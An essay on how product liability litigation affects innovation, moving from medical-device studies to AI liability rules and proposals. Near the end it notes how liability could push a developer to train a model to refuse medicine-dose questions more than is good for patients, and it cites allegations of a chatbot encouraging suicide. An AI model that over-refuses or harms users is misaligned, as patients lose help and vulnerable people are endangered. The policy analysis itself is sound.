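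The first involved reports of device injuries and malfunctions, which the FDA publishes and plaintiffs' lawyers search for potential cases. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device file some reports in bulk, and it kept these from the public. By the time Kaiser Health News exposed the practice in 2019, there were 5.8 million hidden reports. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but additional hidden reports made no difference. Galasso and Luo could therefore compare products with similar total numbers of reports but different numbers of public ones. Where the FDA had hidden more reports, firms faced fewer lawsuits and introduced more new products.

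The second change was the Supreme Court's 2008 decision on federal preemption in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The FDA reviews the riskiest devices through premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. A faster route requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from state liability claims over what the FDA has reviewed, usually the design. Supporters of this rule argue that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the many it helped. After 2008, the yearly chance of litigation over devices with premarket approval fell by about 3 percentage points relative to other high-risk devices.

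Before *Riegel*, litigation over devices with premarket approval reduced new applications by 12 percentage points. Afterward, the estimated effect was about zero. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were mostly about manufacturing mistakes, which have less bearing on new designs. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they write that the fall in litigation prevented any decrease in new products. That claim is too strong, because the margin of error after 2008 is wide enough to include an effect as large as the earlier one.

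A bigger problem with both experiments is that they produce impossibly large estimates. When Galasso and Luo used them to estimate the effect of litigation, they obtained falls of 109, 141 and 353 percentage points in the chance of an application, but a chance of 37 percent cannot fall by more than 37 points. They take these results as a sign that their main estimate may be too low. Another possibility is that hidden reports and *Riegel* also affected new products in other ways. Surgeons who never saw the injury reports may have kept buying the devices, which would have encouraged firms to develop more of them. *Riegel* reduced the expected cost of lawsuits for every device with premarket approval, including devices that had never led to a lawsuit. The experiments support the claim that litigation slows new products, but they can't show by how much.

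### Were the later devices safer?

Devices that firms introduced during litigation later generated roughly 75% fewer reports of death and injury than their earlier devices. The share of all reports that involved serious events was also about 21 percentage points lower. Both improvements were larger for devices introduced after the litigation ended.

However, Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device. Bad publicity could have reduced sales, and a device that fewer people use will injure fewer people even if it is no safer. Measuring the share of events that were serious partly corrects for this, but doctors may have stopped using these brands on their sickest patients, who are the most likely to be seriously harmed. Patents avoid the problem because they don't depend on how many patients use a device. During litigation, the share of patents that mentioned safety or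 a problem such as an error or failure rose by 1.7 percentage points, and it returned to normal afterward. This is better evidence that firms worked on safety, but the increase is small and doesn't show that the work succeeded.

### Expecting a lawsuit and being in one

Timing explains most of the difference between the fall in new products during litigation and the earlier evidence that liability encourages innovation. The economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua had emphasized timing in a theoretical paper in 2012. Before anyone sues, a firm can lower its expected costs by making a safer product. Viscusi and Moore measured costs of this kind in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, and the damage cap study dealt with physicians' expected costs. Once patients have sued, a new design can't undo their injuries and may help their lawyers. The same firm could do more safety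 research because it fears lawsuits and then launch fewer products when they arrive. Galasso and Luo add that some loss to defendants is necessary, because liability that cost them nothing would give firms no reason to be careful.

Most of the implant suppliers that left the market did so to avoid lawsuits they expected, and innovation still fell, so timing does not explain this case. Expected lawsuits encourage safety research only among those who can make the product safer or choose a safer one, and who earn enough from it to stay in the market.

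If producers hold back new devices until a case is over, the fairly modest reform of shortening cases would bring those devices to patients sooner without necessarily reducing what producers owe for the harm they caused. Galasso and Luo cite Joseph Goodwin's proposal for a fixed time limit on multidistrict proceedings. Its effect on new products is untested, and a deadline could also pressure injured patients to settle for less.

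## What Luo and Galasso say about AI liability, and how it has been used

Galasso and Luo's two main pieces on AI contain no data on AI accidents or lawsuits. They presented *Punishing Robots* at a conference in September 2017, when self-driving cars and surgical robots were the obvious examples. Its discussion of AI mostly lists trade-offs for economists to investigate. Their later essay for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, makes recommendations based on the CT scanner and implant studies.

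### Producers and users

As a machine becomes more autonomous, its user has fewer chances to prevent an accident, so Galasso and Luo expect liability to shift toward the producer. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars has the data to predict a hazard and warn people at once. It can also see how people misuse the cars, and redesigning the cars may cost less than changing everyone's habits.

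The transition period, when the machine still needs supervision, is difficult because people struggle to stay alert when a car does most of the driving. US investigators attributed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, despite the manufacturer's warnings. Galasso and Luo would keep users liable where users can still prevent harm, and they suggest that regulators might also require training or a special license. Users who can be sued will want safer equipment, as physicians who face malpractice suits do. Juries already divide responsibility in such cases. According to Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self driving cars*, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and required it to pay $243 million.

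De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, worked out a version of this trade-off for doctors, lawyers and other experts who use generative AI. In their model, the AI is reliable with probability ρ, and its advice is then correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is correct half the time by luck. The overall chance of correct advice is therefore

ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

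The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the expert can't observe how much. The expert can put effort into checking whether the advice is a hallucination. Suppose an operation would harm 30 percent of patients. If ρ is 0.6, about 10 percent of the patients for whom the AI recommends surgery would still be harmed. If ρ is 0.9, the figure is about 2 percent, so the expert gains much less from checking.

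Making the expert liable gives the expert the right incentive to check but the developer little reason to improve the AI. Making the developer liable has the opposite effects. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability is better only when checking is critical, and that developer liability is better once the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked. A more accurate AI can make things worse if experts stop checking too soon. This supports Galasso and Luo's view that liability should move toward producers as a technology matures, but to apply that view, a court would need to know how accurate the AI is.

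Shifting liability toward producers could also slow the technology. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, modeled a monopolist whose research widens the range of conditions in which its robot can operate without a human. Strict liability and negligence both led the manufacturer and the users to take proper care. But moving the manufacturer from negligence to strict liability, with the rule for users unchanged, reduced its research and sales.

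This happens even though accidents cost less overall in the robot's autonomous mode. The manufacturer pays for accidents in that mode, while users are responsible for those that happen when they are in control, so better research adds to the manufacturer's legal costs. The manufacturer is like the start-up in the basic model, which has no existing liability to reduce.

### Regulation, insurance, records and patents

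A federal AI regulator modeled on the FDA could set safety standards and shield approved products from state liability claims. Galasso and Luo think this would make liability more predictable and so encourage research. The regulator could also replace differing state rules. In September 2017, fewer than half the states explicitly allowed any testing of self-driving cars. That month the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set federal rules for these cars, but it did not become law.

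The drawback is reduced flexibility. A regulator may know too little about a new technology to set good standards, and standards that are hard to change can push research in the wrong direction. In 2017, state regulators could not agree on whether to allow cars without steering wheels or brake pedals on public roads. The predictability of preemption also depends on its wording. A year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* that federal law did not displace Vermont's tort law.

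High liability could also keep new firms out of the market. Plaintiffs may prefer to sue companies with money, but those companies are better able to survive a lawsuit and to promise to cover their suppliers' legal costs. A small AI company may not find an insurer, because insurers lack data on how often a new product causes harm and how costly the harm is.

AI products can record what happened before an accident, which might help the two sides settle sooner. Galasso and Luo suggest that manufacturers may choose to build in such records for this reason, and that the law could require them if manufacturers don't. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out that records can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which is a reason to doubt that firms will keep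 them voluntarily. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log its use. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. This makes the case for requiring records stronger than Galasso and Luo suggest.

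A company that can use patents or other intellectual property to stop rivals from copying a safety feature can charge more for it. But if customers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, one company's accident may scare them away from the whole industry. A large company might then gain by sharing its safety features with competitors. Galasso and Luo also ask how to divide damages when one company builds on another's invention, but they don't answer the question.

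### The Brookings essay

The Brookings essay, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, probably dates from early 2021, since it cites a 2021 journal article and describes the CT study, published that May, as forthcoming. Galasso and Luo were responding to a February 2020 European Commission report on liability for AI and robots.

Luo and Galasso recommend that manufacturers and operators of AI products report failures and accidents to a central agency, as drug companies and airlines do, and that the agency share what it learns with consumers, courts and the media. They hope that AI users will then demand safer products, as hospitals did after the CT accidents.

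Their later research on the FDA's hidden injury reports suggests that publishing AI incidents could lead to more lawsuits and so slow the release of new products, even as it increases the demand for safety. The essay doesn't mention this drawback. It is a reason to expect AI companies to resist publication, but not a good reason for secrecy, since users can't avoid a danger they don't know about.

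Galasso and Luo's other recommendation concerns suppliers of general-purpose inputs, such as large data and software providers. Like polymers, AI technology developed for a few uses can later spread cheaply to many others. Its suppliers might refuse to serve risky but valuable applications, as DuPont refused to serve implant makers. Some chip makers also refused to supply implant companies, according to a Medtronic executive. Where this happens, Galasso and Luo think an exemption like the 1998 implant act may be worthwhile, but only in targeted cases, because an exempt supplier has no reason to charge dangerous customers more or turn them away.

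Galasso and Luo take this point from a 2005 paper by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on harm that a manufacturer's customers cause to other people. If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, and everyone can see how much the manufacturer invests in safety, making the customers liable is enough. Hay and Spier argue that if customers can't pay for all of it, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall can be better. Galasso and Luo apply the argument to suppliers and the firms that buy from them.

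For example, suppose one start-up's product will cause $10 million in expected harm but the start-up can pay only $4 million, while another start-up's product is harmless. A supplier that is liable for the remaining $6 million, and can tell the two apart, will charge the first start-up $6 million more. That start-up will go ahead only if its product is worth the full $10 million in harm. A supplier that can't tell them apart might charge each of them $3 million more, which could put the harmless one out of business while still undercharging the dangerous one. Or it might refuse to sell to either. The case for supplier liability therefore depends on how much the supplier can find out about its customers.

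An exemption could also change how companies organize themselves. The implant act protects suppliers only if they don't design or make the device, so Galasso and Luo warn that similar rules may discourage firms from both supplying inputs and designing or making the final product. An AI developer might then avoid helping a hospital adapt its model, even if helping would make the result safer.

### Who has used this work

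Galasso and Luo's influence on the debate over AI liability appears to be small. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists six citations of their chapter *Punishing Robots*. IDEAS, a related index, lists four separate works that cite it, one of which is their own implant study. The others are a survey of AI policy by the three editors of the book containing the chapter, a dataset on the occupations and industries most exposed to AI, and a 2022 article by Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser on liability and the launch of smart products. Of these three, only Dawid and Muehlheusser's article is mainly about liability. Both indexes cover economics much better than law or policy, so they probably miss some citations.

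De Chiara and colleagues cite the damage cap and implant studies in a footnote that lists many works on liability and innovation without discussing their results. Langlais and Li ask almost the same question as *Punishing Robots* but do not cite Galasso and Luo. Ramakrishnan compares AI developers with component makers, as Galasso and Luo had, but he supports the comparison with a 2012 ruling by the California Supreme Court. Economists and lawyers seem to have arrived at many of the same questions independently.

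### Current laws and proposals

The European Union has moved toward producer liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. As De Chiara and colleagues explain, it extends strict liability to software and AI systems. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, so the directive's effect on AI will depend largely on what courts consider a defect in a model that people use for many purposes. The directive also applies to makers of defective components, which can include a developer whose model is part of another company's product.

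The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have introduced a presumption that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of harms. By Galasso and Luo's reasoning, that could have increased operators' demand for safer AI, as malpractice liability increased physicians' demand for safer technology.

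In the United States, Congress has not settled who pays when AI causes harm, and for now courts mostly apply ordinary tort law, case by case. *Punishing Robots* discussed a federal bill on self-driving cars, but general-purpose models raise the question of supplier liability much more directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the country's default way of governing the most advanced AI. It notes that the most prominent proposed AI laws relied on negligence, citing California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

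The proposal that differs most from the implant act comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their AI models cause. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Developers that publish a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

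The model bill would do nearly the reverse of the implant act, by making the developer liable and exempting the companies that build products with its model. It would also void contracts that force those companies to cover the developer's legal costs. Many of the suppliers that stayed in the implant market in the 1990s had insisted on similar contracts. However, the bill applies only to catastrophes and leaves existing negligence and product liability claims in place.

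### Are AI developers like implant suppliers?

DuPont left the implant market because its legal costs there far exceeded its revenue. A company whose main business is AI can't leave AI so easily, but it can turn away particular customers. An electric utility might bring in a tiny share of a developer's revenue and a large share of its risk under the model bill, since a power failure could count as a catastrophe. For customers like this, the comparison with implants is close. Voiding indemnity contracts would make refusals more likely. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it and charge the risky ones more. Polymer suppliers could not easily do this, because learning how risky each implant was would have cost them too much.

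A developer can also withdraw from a risky use without losing a customer, by training its model to refuse certain questions. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might make the model refuse far more often than is good for patients. Galasso and Luo measured innovation by patents and product launches, which would not show this kind of loss.

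Suppliers of general-purpose AI also can't foresee everything that people will do with it. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model and carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. The original developer would be in much the same position as DuPont, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make it pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to distrust the university.

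But most of what made DuPont a poor target for lawsuits does not apply to a developer that hosts its own model. The developer can test the model for dangerous behavior, train it to behave differently, monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. These safeguards are imperfect, but a polymer supplier has nothing like them. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control and so is closer to DuPont, although it chose to do so and could have tested the model first.

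Some AI developers also treat their customers differently from the way the implant suppliers did. The Future of Life Institute says that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. But Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts customers and commits Microsoft to reducing the risk. A large supplier can evidently find it profitable to take on its customers' liability, at least when those customers matter to its business.

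### For and against strict developer liability

The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence, and that smaller firms have little ability to test or fix the models they buy. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a related objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law requires provable negligence. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil also argues negligence can't deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent.

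Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a compromise in which operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers would pay when nobody was negligent. This would give manufacturers a reason to research dangers that ordinary care can't remove.

Ramakrishnan thinks that courts can solve most of these problems without strict liability. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a court could let the jury infer negligence from that alone, or require the developer to prove that it was careful. A court could also find a developer negligent for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Early lawsuits suggest that at least some plaintiffs can find specific facts to allege. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed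 a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety researchers.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause without paying them for all the good. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. This reply is strong for everyday uses but weaker against the model bill, which concerns only catastrophes. Even under that bill, a developer might still restrict useful work in fields such as biology or computer security.

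Very large disasters raise a different problem, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The costs and probabilities below come from that example. The last two columns assume that the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion and considers only its average cost.

| Safety program | Program cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
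|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Negligence can do better because a careful developer owes no damages. If courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, it costs the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic program. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would also encourage the comprehensive program, but with these numbers, if courts required that program, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

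This objection doesn't apply to every case under the model bill. The developer in the example could pay for a $1 billion disaster in full, so strict liability would give it the right incentive. For disasters that would bankrupt the developer, Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule is enough and that governments need to regulate AI before its release. Chen et al. reach a similar conclusion in a model of AI liability. They find that damages above the actual harm can stop firms from making products too autonomous, but that regulation can work better than liability against extreme risks.
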